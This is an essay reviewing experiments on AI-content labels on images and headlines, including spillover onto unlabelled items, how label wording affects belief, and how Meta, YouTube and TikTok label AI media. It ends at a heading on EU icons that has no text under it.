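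But the "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. Willingness to share these headlines was 5.7 points lower among people who saw both stamps than among people who saw none. The model predicts no change for these headlines, so something it leaves out must have affected the answers. A headline without a stamp may look second-rate next to others marked "TRUE", or people may worry about what their friends will think if they share something unverified. Either way, people would be less willing to share accurate reporting that fact-checkers have not reviewed.

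Both systems still roughly doubled the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and their willingness to share false ones. However, the stamps covered three-quarters of the false headlines, far more than fact-checkers could cover on a real platform. Pennycook and colleagues also cite a leaked 2017 email suggesting that Facebook took more than three days to apply its "disputed" notice after fact-checkers disputed an article. During that delay, a false story would gain credibility from the warnings on other stories.

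### Explaining what a missing warning means

The sharing experiment seems to suggest that telling people a missing warning does not mean a story is true fails to prevent the implied truth effect. Before they began, participants read that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. The group with only "FALSE" stamps also read that unchecked headlines and headlines found to be true would have no stamp. Mitrevska and colleagues therefore say the effect "survives explaining the labeling policy".

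This is accurate, but the explanation gave participants a good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. After 12 headlines were stamped "FALSE", 16 of the remaining 20 were true, so an unstamped headline was 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% for a headline in the group without stamps. Once the "TRUE" stamps were added, half of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp was uninformative. An explanation that makes both facts clear should produce the implied truth effect in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps and remove it in the group that saw both kinds, which is roughly what happened.

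Some participants (38.3%) thought the unstamped headlines had all been checked and verified, even though they had just read that some might be unchecked. In the 2017 experiment, which had no such explanation, the figure was 21.5%. The warnings also differed, so this comparison does not show that explaining the policy backfired. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers would have to give it to only some participants, but everyone in the sharing experiment got one.

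The design of *UnexpectedParrots* is suitable for studying AI labels because only some respondents are warned about labelling errors. An honest warning like this might correct people who think every unlabelled image has passed a check. It should not completely remove the labels' effect on belief in unlabelled images unless a missing label gives no information about an image's origin.

The spillover may also be weaker when the label is about AI rather than truth. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. This is weak evidence against an effect, because in one of the experiments in Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), the label itself lowered perceived accuracy by only 0.12 points on a six-point scale. A spillover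 a third of that size would be 0.04 points, which could easily go undetected even in a large survey.

### The effect with images

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the implied authenticity effect in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, most of them about politics. Six posts had photographs of real events published by news outlets, such as one of Donald Trump in a safety vest. The other six had images that fact-checkers had identified as fake, nearly all made or altered with AI. One showed the boxer Mike Tyson in the ring with a Palestinian flag.

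Participants answered the question "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person.

Both labels lowered the ratings of the images they were on, by 0.27 SD for "AI-generated" (0.13 to 0.42) and 0.28 SD for "Misleading" (0.17 to 0.39). These similar effects don't establish that the choice between a process label and a harm label makes no difference, because the small print under both labels disclosed the use of AI. Under "AI-generated" it read, in translation, "This post contains media generated with artificial intelligence." The line under "Misleading" had the same wording and added that the post "may be misleading".

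Both groups were therefore told about AI, which made "Misleading" a hybrid label. The experiment compared two headings above similar explanations, and participants who read the explanations learned much the same from either. It cannot show how well "Misleading" would work alone. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a difference of 0.11 SD, roughly what Wittenberg and colleagues found when they added a warning to a statement about AI.

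The labels reduced belief more for convincing fakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the Tyson picture averaged 0.39 without a label and about 0.26 with the label "AI-generated". Belief in a picture of British police and imams fell only from 0.11 to 0.09, because few people believed it even without a label.

#### Photographs gained more than unlabelled AI images

After seeing a label, people rated unlabelled images 0.057 SD higher (0.014 to 0.100), or 0.019 higher on the 0 to 1 scale. This would move the average viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

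Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, a statistically reliable change, while belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two increases was not statistically reliable either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to establish whether they differ.

If the pattern is real, it is fairly good news. Without labels, participants substantially doubted events that really happened, giving the six photographs average ratings between 0.53 and 0.74. The labels reduced these doubts a little. Counting the fall for labelled images and both rises, ratings across the 12 posts moved about 0.03 closer to the truth on average, mostly because of the three labelled images.

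The estimate may partly reflect the order in which people saw the posts. The analysis treats people as exposed to labels only after they have seen their first one, so ratings in the "exposed" category tend to come later in the survey than the others. If people became more trusting as they went through the posts, some of the rise would be unrelated to labels. The statistical model adjusts for the image and the participant's characteristics, but not for a post's position in the sequence.

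The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and rated their own internet skills at 4.3 out of 5. The rise seemed to shrink by roughly 0.002 per year of age, so it might disappear among people not much older than 40. This trend may not hold among older Instagram users, because it was one of several interactions the researchers examined and only four participants were 65 or over.

### Partial labelling and belief in true claims

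Pawelczyk and colleagues used photographs of real events and AI images of things that had not happened as shown, so their question could not separate doubt about a picture from doubt about a claim. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments that dealt with this problem by having people judge political news posts in which AI images accompanied some true claims.

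Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images, as a process label should. They also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with those images and less willing to share them, so truthful posts with AI images lose some of their audience. The researchers had suspected that people would confuse whether an image is authentic with whether the claim next to it is true, and this result suggests that they were right.

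Labelling only some of the content made the rest seem more authentic, so the small rise that Pawelczyk and colleagues found is less likely to be due to chance or the order of their posts. The researchers had wondered whether people would take a missing label as a sign that a claim is true, but they report a rise in perceived authenticity, which does not show that partial labelling makes people believe more false claims. Evidence for that comes mainly from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose participants believed more of the false claims shown with human-made images when AI images had labels.

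### An average of zero with two opposing effects

In *It Works When It Works* (2025), Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong report different results for political images. Labels made people think humans were less involved in creating an image, whether or not it was AI-generated. But the labels did not change how truthful the images seemed, or how likely people said they were to engage with them.

A follow-up experiment tested whether seeing labelled AI images would make later, unlabelled AI images seem more human-made. The overall effect was close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that seeing labels led people to infer that an unlabelled image was authentic but also made them more sceptical, and that these two reactions almost cancelled out.

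Randomly deciding who sees labels reveals only the sum of these two reactions. To separate them, researchers usually need to measure scepticism as well, and a common method is mediation analysis. In its simplest form, it divides the effect like this:

total effect = (a × b) + remaining effect

Here a is how much the labels increase scepticism, and b is how much each unit of scepticism changes the belief that an unlabelled image is human-made. The remaining effect includes all other ways the labels change that belief, including any inference from a missing label.

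To take invented figures, suppose that labels raise scepticism by 0.2 SD and that each SD of scepticism lowers perceived human origin by 0.3 SD. Scepticism then lowers perceived human origin by 0.06 SD. If the total effect is zero, the remaining effect must be +0.06 SD, about the size of the rise that Pawelczyk and colleagues found. A real implied authenticity effect could therefore exist even when the total effect is zero.

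The estimate of a is sound because participants are randomly assigned to see labels or not, but b is much less certain because researchers cannot randomly assign scepticism. Sceptical people may also be better at spotting AI images, and would then rate them as less human-made even if scepticism itself had no effect. If the true value of b in the example were −0.1 instead of −0.3, scepticism would contribute only −0.02 SD, and the hidden implied authenticity effect would shrink to +0.02 SD.

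Cause and effect could also run the other way, because deciding that an unlabelled image is fake may make someone more sceptical. The remaining effect is whatever is left over, so calling it implied authenticity assumes that it includes little else, such as people paying less attention to unlabelled images. The near-zero total is therefore much better established than the sizes of the two effects behind it.

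The explanation is still plausible, and it would matter to a platform. An average of zero could mean that labels have no side effects, or that they make some people too trusting of unlabelled images and others too suspicious. The balance could also change over time if people got used to labels and became less sceptical, because they might still take a missing label to mean that an image is real.

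### How far the question explains the disagreement

The table compares the experiments. A positive spillover means that people believed the unlabelled items more, or were more willing to share them.

| Study | Question asked | Wording | Share labelled | Effect on labelled items | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pennycook and colleagues, accuracy** | How accurate is the headline's claim? | "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" | Half of false headlines | −0.032 on a 0–1 scale | +0.011 |
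| **Pennycook and colleagues, sharing** | Would you consider sharing this? | "FALSE" | Three-quarters of false headlines | −13.7 points | +6.4 points if false, +3.6 if true |
| **Pawelczyk and colleagues** | Did the event shown take place? | "AI-generated" or "Misleading", both with small print about AI | Half of AI images | −0.27 and −0.28 SD | +0.057 SD |
| ***The Unintended Consequences*** | Is the image authentic? Is the post true? Would you share it? | AI label | Some of the content | Lower on all three, even for true claims | Higher perceived authenticity |
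| ***It Works When It Works*** | How involved were humans? Is the image truthful? Would you engage with it? | AI label | Earlier images labelled, later ones not | Less perceived human involvement, no change in the others | Near zero for unlabelled AI images |

The best evidence on how much the effect of labels depends on the question asked comes from a December 2023 experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which asked the same people how credible the image was and whether they believed the claim. On average, the labels lowered the image's credibility by 0.34 SD and belief in the claim by 0.25 SD, so the effect on belief was about a quarter smaller.

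The difference between the survey questions may also help explain why "AI-generated" had nearly twice as large an effect in Germany (−0.27 SD) as in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment (−0.14 SD). The German question was about the event in the picture, while the American one was about the post's claim. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including the different country, the time between the surveys and the real photographs in their set.

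A difference of a quarter is not enough to explain why *It Works When It Works* found no change in perceived truthfulness while *The Unintended Consequences* found less belief even in true claims. Both studies asked about truth, but the kind of content people judged may matter more. A news post makes a claim in words, and someone who distrusts the picture can easily start to doubt those words. It is less obvious what it means for a political image to be truthful, so participants may have understood the question in different ways. Labels may also have reduced perceived truthfulness in *It Works When It Works* by too little for the experiment to detect.

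The question participants were asked explains even less about the spillovers. The study that asked about human involvement found almost no spillover, while the studies that asked about events and authenticity found a positive one. A missing label should have had the most influence in the human involvement study, because AI labels describe how an image was made.

The kind of image better explains why the two studies' results differ. The follow-up in *It Works When It Works* measured the effect on unlabelled AI images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues did not find a reliable rise for those either. Their clear result was for real photographs. People may notice something odd about many AI images and so give a missing label less weight, whereas a real photograph contains nothing to contradict its authenticity. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. An experiment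 could test this by showing people unlabelled real and AI-generated images and asking about the origin, the event and the claim for each one.

### Whether the spillover outweighs the benefit

Even a small rise in belief could do more harm than good if it affects many more fakes than the labels do. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that warnings would increase average belief in false headlines if they reached fewer than about a third of them. The break-even point comes from a simple formula:

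break-even share = R ÷ (D + R)

R is the rise in belief for each unlabelled fake, and D is the drop for each labelled one. Average belief in fakes falls if the share of fakes with a label is above the break-even point.

| Evidence | Drop (D) | Rise (R) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headlines, accuracy** | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% |
| **False headlines, sharing** | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
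| **Images, average rise** | 0.092 | 0.019 | 17% |
| **Images, rise for unlabelled AI images only** | 0.092 | 0.011 | 11% |

Real platforms may be above this point for AI images. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes on sensitive subjects. If Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures applied to those posts, the labels would lower average belief in the deepfakes, but by much less than labelling all of them would.

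The result is less favourable if the calculation includes real photographs with false captions. These never get an AI label, so labels on other images can only make them more convincing. If they gained as much belief as the photographs in the German experiment, and a third of deepfakes were labelled, labels would reduce total belief in false posts only if misused photographs were no more common than deepfakes. This estimate is rough at best, because the German photographs all showed real events and participants were not asked about a false caption.

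The formula also assumes that the rise stays the same however many fakes carry labels. The rise should be smaller when labels are rare, since a missing label is then only weak evidence that an image is real. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge this. A platform that labels very few fakes might therefore cause hardly any spillover. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that comparing the rise with the drop can hide how much harm the rise does. A tiny increase in belief across a huge number of unlabelled fakes could have serious consequences.

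### Labelling photographs as well

The success of the "TRUE" stamps suggests giving photographs their own label. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing "Human-made" or "Verified" alongside AI labels, and Mitrevska and colleagues suggest labelling both human and AI content so that a missing label is less ambiguous. Neither group tested whether this removes the implied authenticity effect. Mitrevska and colleagues labelled some faces "Made by a human", but measured brain activity and eye movements, not belief.

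The effect of the stamps may not carry over to images, because "TRUE" means that somebody has checked the claim, while "Human-made" describes only the picture. A "Human-made" label would be accurate on the photograph of Saddam Hussein passed off as Maduro, but readers who took it as a mark of approval would be more likely to believe the false caption. Labelling human-made images could therefore make unlabelled AI images less convincing and misused photographs more convincing. A "Verified" label would be riskier still, because it does not specify what somebody has verified.

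Photographs without the new label could also be believed less, as the unstamped true headlines were. Many genuine pictures have lost their provenance record or never had one. An eyewitness's photograph of an attack might look suspicious next to an agency picture with a complete record, even though both are real.

People also don't always treat information about an image's origin as a reason to trust it. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested provenance information with 595 social media users in the United States and Britain. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the information often lowered trust and led people to doubt deceptive media. This doubt is useful for deceptive media, but a label for photographs would need to reassure people about genuine ones.

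A mistaken "Human-made" label on an AI image would probably be worse than no label, because it gives viewers a reason to trust an image they might otherwise have doubted. A platform that labels photographs would therefore need strong evidence for each one, such as an intact signed record from the camera. An AI detector's failure to flag the image would not be enough. Wording such as "Camera photo, caption not checked" might also make viewers less likely to think the caption has been verified too.

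## Experiments with headlines and written messages

Researchers who study image labels have mostly compared one short label with another, or with no label. They have rarely told participants what "AI-generated" means or varied how much of the work AI did. Researchers who study text have done both, and some have also measured whether a label changes people's opinions. Platforms and newsrooms label text and images in much the same words, so some of these results may also apply to images.

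### "AI-generated" compared with "False"

For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, run in 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, eight true and eight false. Each headline had two versions, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the article, and participants saw one of the two at random. Half the participants rated each headline's accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half said how likely they were to share it.

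Labelling the ChatGPT headlines as AI-generated lowered their rated accuracy by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33). The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help people tell them apart. A "False" label on false headlines lowered rated accuracy by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much, so people evidently do not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

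Participants doubted the headlines because of the label, not the writing. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals, and adding the label removed almost all of that advantage. They also found human-written headlines less credible when the researchers wrongly labelled them as AI-generated.

The drop in willingness to share was smaller, at 0.12 points, and could be due to chance. But participants were reluctant to share the headlines, rating their willingness at 2.29 out of 6 on average, so a label had little room to lower it.

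### What readers think AI did

In their second experiment, run in March 2024, Altay and Gilardi gave some American and British participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them the headlines. The table shows how much the label changed combined accuracy and sharing ratings, compared with a group that saw no labels.

| Definition participants read | Change in ratings (six-point scale) |
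|---|---|
| **None** | −0.10 |
| **Weak:** a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No reliable change |
| **Medium:** a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No reliable change |
| **Strong:** AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The label had about the same effect with no definition as with the strong definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see "AI-generated" without an explanation assume that AI did everything.

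That is probably too simple, because two groups can become equally doubtful for different reasons. When the researchers asked participants directly what the label means, their answers were more mixed. They agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also tended to agree that it had been used in lesser ways, such as writing a first draft. They tended to disagree that AI had chosen the topic (3.29). PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* describes another study, in which people read articles with bylines that mentioned AI. Most of them imagined some kind of collaboration between AI and a human writer.

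The definitions vary in how much work AI did, but the strong one also leaves out the journalist mentioned in the weak and medium ones. Under the medium definition, AI wrote the first draft, yet the label had no reliable effect. Participants may therefore have cared more about whether a person was in charge than about who wrote the words. To separate these two factors, researchers would need to test a definition in which AI does all the writing and a journalist checks it.

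A platform would also struggle to reproduce these conditions. Participants read the definition, answered a question about it and then read it again. Few people scrolling through a feed would open an explanation.

### "Influenced", "assisted" and "generated"

Choosing a more specific word is a shorter way to tell readers how much AI did. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), Merle, Schneider and Krueger compared the labels "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Each of their 415 American participants read a short article about a fashion trend, attributed to either Reuters or a company blog. One of the three labels appeared near the headline, and a footnote explained the terms.

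Participants rated how believable, accurate and authentic the article was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.03 for "AI-influenced", 4.41 for "AI-assisted" and 3.85 for "AI-generated". The gap between "AI-influenced" and "AI-generated" is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, far larger than most label effects on images. The wording had no reliable effect on trust in the source, which depended more on whether the article came from Reuters or the blog.

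Several features of the experiment probably enlarged the gap. The researchers excluded 85 of their 500 recruits for failing checks, including 53 who could not correctly recall the label, so the results cover only people who noticed and remembered it. The footnote also showed participants that their article's label was one of three grades. A person can also reasonably call an AI-written article less "authentic" without doubting anything it reports.

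Every participant saw some AI label, so the results don't show whether "AI-influenced" would lower credibility compared with no label. The scores also don't make it the best choice for a newsroom, because the three terms describe different ways of working. Using "AI-influenced" for an article that AI wrote would gain readers' trust by misinforming them. The footnote for "AI-generated" mentioned human editing, but that label still scored lowest, which suggests that human editing does not remove all of readers' doubt.

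More explanation can increase doubt. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The detailed disclosures listed the tasks AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosures, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred them.

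This seems to contradict the result for the weak and medium definitions, which also mentioned a human and removed the doubt. Perhaps a long notice above every article keeps drawing attention to AI, and an address for reporting errors leads readers to expect them. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were so few participants. Participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues checked an article's source more often when it had a disclosure, but they said in interviews that they did so mainly out of interest in the topic.

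### Four studies that disagree

Most experiments on AI labels recruit volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than other people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a panel recruited by randomly sampling British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

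The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income. It did not reliably change support for the policy or concern about misinformation online.

Half the participants read a few neutral sentences about generative AI and its use in newsrooms before they read the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points in this group, compared with roughly 0.24 points among the other participants. Both figures are estimates based on the average effect and the reported difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues had expected the introduction to increase the label's effect, and suggest that it instead made AI seem more normal. If so, the effect may shrink as people get used to AI.

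Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found no effect of labels on how persuasive messages were. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message of about 100 words arguing for a position on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. Some participants were told that the message came from an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, some were told that it came from a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about its author.

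The messages raised support for the position by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The rise was 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with neither. Across the two labelled groups, 92% of people believed the label, so disbelief cannot explain why the rises were so similar. The confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.7 to 2.0 points, so the label could have reduced the messages' effect by almost a fifth. The AI label also made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

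In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a study from China, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people eight posts about food safety and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 had written all eight. Four were accurate, and four were based on rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

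Without the notice, people rated accurate posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones on a five-point scale. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points, and the published model implies that it raised the credibility of false posts by 0.71 points. As a result, people who saw the notice rated false posts just as credible as accurate ones.

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, found that labels had almost no effect on perceived accuracy in a similar setting. They showed 800 Chinese participants one true and one false news story, and one true and one false advertisement. One group saw "Content generated by AI" with a yellow warning sign on every item, and the other saw no labels. Both groups rated the false news story's accuracy at 4.64 on a seven-point scale.

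This study also has weaknesses. The researchers filled the labelled group before recruiting the other, so assignment was not strictly random. The true items came from people rather than AI, so half the labels were wrong. People's willingness to share showed a weak version of Lin and Zhang's pattern. With labels, it fell by 0.18 points for true items and rose by 0.10 points for false ones, a small but statistically reliable difference.

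The table shows each change in perceived accuracy or credibility as a percentage of the full length of the scale, so that the studies are comparable. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gallegos and colleagues tested false content.

| Experiment | How the label described the content | Accurate or broadly factual content | False content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altay and Gilardi, first** | Generated by AI | About −4% | About −4% |
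| **Altay and Gilardi, second** | Text generated by AI | About −2% | About −2% |
| **Wang and colleagues** | Generated by ChatGPT | −4% | n/a |
| **Gallegos and colleagues** | From an "expert AI model" | No reliable change | n/a |
| **Lin and Zhang** | "Detected" as AI-generated | −5% | +18% |
| **Li and Yang** | Generated by AI | No reliable change | No reliable change |

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

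#### Country and topic

Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese optimism about technology helps explain their result. But Li and Yang recruited from the same online panel in the same spring, also used health-related material, and found no such rise. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect a quarter of that size. Results from American experiments also conflict, so country is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

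It may still matter in other countries. Altay and Gilardi note that in the nine-term survey, Americans viewed people who post AI-generated content negatively, while Mexicans and Brazilians viewed them positively. None of the experiments in the table took place in Latin America.

Differences in topic don't explain the mixed results either. Wang and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues both studied public policy content, but only Wang and colleagues found a drop in perceived accuracy.

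#### Accuracy or attitude

Wang and colleagues provide the best test of whether the results depend on the outcome measured, because they asked the same people about accuracy and support for the policy. Perceived accuracy fell by 4% of the scale. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that support fell by less than 3%, and perhaps not at all. This makes sense, since a person can think an article on basic income is unreliable and still support the policy.

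However, that cannot fully explain the null result on persuasion, because Gallegos and colleagues measured accuracy too. Their figures rule out a drop as large as the British one, but not one as small as the drop in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment. The studies' results may therefore differ less than their titles suggest.

Labels sometimes change attitudes. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. By contrast, *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments that found AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions and attitudes. That analysis covered chatbots and newscasts as well as written messages, so it provides little evidence about any one label.

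#### Expertise and evidence

The word "expert" may have offset some of the doubt that "AI" would otherwise have caused. According to a 2025 preprint of the persuasion study, participants also picked a number from 1 to 10 to determine which of several supposed expert models they would hear from, which may have made the source seem more authoritative. No platform labels posts this way. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to plainer labels, and none of these studies compared "expert AI model" with "AI model".

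The messages also gave readers more than the label to judge, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation in each one. In the research on health corrections, strong arguments partly made up for the "AI-written" label. Altay and Gilardi also cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which a label reduced trust in news articles, but did so much less when the article listed its sources. A bare headline has no such evidence, so its readers have more reason to rely on the label.

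#### Wording and contrast

Lin and Zhang's notice was the only one in the table that included the word "detected". Some readers may have thought that the platform had inspected the post and found no problem other than the use of AI. This might explain why false posts gained credibility, but not why accurate posts lost it. Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims more credible, and with coldness, which makes good explanations less credible. They devised this explanation after finding the opposite of what they had predicted, so it needs to be tested separately.

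Their participants also saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, whereas everyone in Li and Yang's labelled group saw only labelled items. This contrast seems to strengthen a label's effect. In a study that Altay and Gilardi describe, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Still, a stronger contrast should make an effect larger, not reverse it. The rise for false posts comes from only four posts in one experiment, so until someone replicates it, it is safer to assume that an "AI-generated" label slightly lowers the perceived accuracy of text.

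### Which results apply to images

That small drop in belief for true content very likely applies to images too. In separate image experiments, Höltervennhoff and colleagues and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* both found that people believed true claims less when the accompanying AI images had labels.

A text generator writes the claim itself and can get it wrong, whereas an image generator usually has no part in the caption. An AI label on a picture is therefore weaker evidence about the caption than the same label on an article is about the article's claims. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports at least one invented claim in 41% of 100 articles that software had flagged as AI-generated, and in 5% of 100 that it had classed as human. The flagged articles may also have come from less careful newsrooms,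 but readers still have a sound reason to trust an AI-labelled article slightly less.

An AI label is much stronger evidence about a picture than about a written argument. The strength of an argument for paying college athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. A news photograph persuades people because a camera recorded the scene, and it loses that force once they learn that AI generated it. The finding that labels do not make written messages less persuasive should therefore not reassure people who post AI images as evidence, or discourage platforms from labelling them. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in claims posted with misleading images. The null result is more likely to hold for an AI picture that merely decorates an opinion piece.

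The difference between the effects of "AI-generated" and "False" on headlines also does not carry over exactly to images. On headlines, "AI-generated" had about a third of the effect of "False". On misleading images, Wittenberg and colleagues found that "AI-generated" lowered belief about three-fifths as much as "False" did, and they could not rule out that the two labels work equally well. This is consistent with provenance mattering more for a picture than for a sentence, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

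Stating how much AI did is the most useful labeling idea to borrow from text research, but also the riskiest. People may well doubt an image less if it is labeled "edited with AI" than if it is labeled "AI-generated", as they doubted headlines less when AI had only improved the style. For text, that reassurance is often justified, because polishing a sentence need not change what it reports. In a picture, however, a small edit can supply all of the false evidence. The image of Hugo Chávez's mausoleum in ruins began as a real photograph, so "edited with AI" would have been an accurate label, even though the edit was what made the building look bombed.

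## Labels in use on platforms and in law

In May 2024, Meta began labelling posts across its platforms "Made with AI" whenever its software found the signals that AI tools write into an image file. Photo editors such as Photoshop can write these signals after a minor correction, so the label also appeared on photographs of real scenes. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), photographers and other creators protested widely.

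In July 2024 Meta changed its label to "AI info". In a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, the company said its labels had not always "aligned with people's expectations" and gave retouching tools as an example. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarises Meta's account, adds that the labels on minor edits had surprised many creators. At first Meta changed only the wording, and PetaPixel pointed out that a photographer who used Photoshop still got the same label as someone who generated a whole picture. Meta changed that rule in September.

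| From | Words | Images with the label on the post |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2024** | "Made with AI" | Any image with a readable AI signal, including light edits |
| **July 2024** | "AI info" | The same images |
| **September 2024** | "AI info" | Images that AI created; for images it only modified, the information is in a menu |

The September rule still applies, according to Meta's help page.

"Made with AI" was misleading on a retouched photograph. "AI info" is hard to fault on any image only because it is so vague. Viewers cannot tell from it whether AI made the whole picture or removed a speck of dust, and few seem to look further. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen reports a remark by Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with AI labels. The figure is second-hand and probably counts taps, so many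 more people may have read the label without tapping it.

Since September 2024, Meta's wording has also been vaguer than it needs to be. The text that goes with the label, as quoted in EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*, reads "Content in this post may have been modified with AI", which understates AI's role in a wholly generated picture. Most images that get the label automatically are now ones that AI created, so Meta could go back to "Made with AI" for those with much less risk of offending photographers.

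The rule has a worse effect on altered news pictures. If the image file showing Hugo Chávez's ruined mausoleum had recorded that AI modified a photograph, Meta would have put no label on the post, though it would have labelled a picture of a kitten generated entirely by AI. Meta sorts images by how much of the work AI did, which is a poor guide to how much they deceive. A missing label on Instagram is also weaker evidence than before that AI was not used, because unlabelled images now include some that Meta's software has identified as altered by AI.

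Meta requires people to label realistic AI video and audio, but not images. An image therefore gets a label only if its file contains a signal that AI was used or the person posting it chooses to disclose this. Social Media Today reported that viewers have to open an ad's three-dot menu and choose "About this ad" to find the AI disclosure.

Instagram's newest labels describe accounts. In 2026 it tested an optional "AI creator" label, stating that a profile "posts content that was generated or modified with AI". Metricool's *Instagram's New AI Label Rule* reports that Instagram is renaming the label "AI-generated profile" and requiring it on any profile that features a person generated or largely created with AI. The new label shows that the person isn't real, but not whether a particular picture is real or a claim is true. The Oversight Board (2026) wants Meta to go further by adopting separate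 rules for AI content and showing, at scale, details of where media came from.

### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube initially used different wording. It announced in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* that a label would appear in a video's expanded description, with a more prominent one on the video itself for subjects such as health, news and elections. "Synthetic" was an unfortunate choice because people in the nine-term survey did not closely associate it with AI.

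In May 2026 YouTube moved the label to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture in Shorts, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. It now uses this format for all photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered, whatever the subject. Social Media Today describes the new notice as an "AI" information tag. Viewers should connect this wording with AI more easily than they did "synthetic", but it does not distinguish an invented scene from altered footage.

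YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts beauty filters, background blur and other edits that would not mislead viewers about what happened. It requires disclosure when AI alters footage of a real place or makes it look as if a real person has been arrested. A video of the mausoleum in ruins would therefore need a visible label on YouTube, while Meta's rule for modified images would leave the equivalent picture without one.

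YouTube also labels some videos automatically. A creator who thinks the software is wrong can usually remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. They cannot remove it if they used YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata, or YouTube applied the label after manual review. The option to remove labels protects people whose real footage the software mislabels, but it also lets deceptive posters remove correct labels, at least until someone at YouTube reviews the video.

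YouTube's instructions on AI disclosure do not mention its "Captured with a camera" notice, so they do not explain how to interpret a video that has neither that notice nor an AI label, which is when viewers most need help.

TikTok chose the words "AI-generated" for its labels in 2023. Wessel describes TikTok as more proactive than Meta because TikTok requires labels on realistic AI content, adds some labels automatically and is testing controls over how much AI content people see.

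Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (July 2026) reports that TikTok was educating its users about AI. It argues that the labels might not work, partly by citing research that found little change in engagement. Engagement is a narrow test of a process label, which can lower belief without changing engagement, as Wittenberg and colleagues found.

### The European Union's icons

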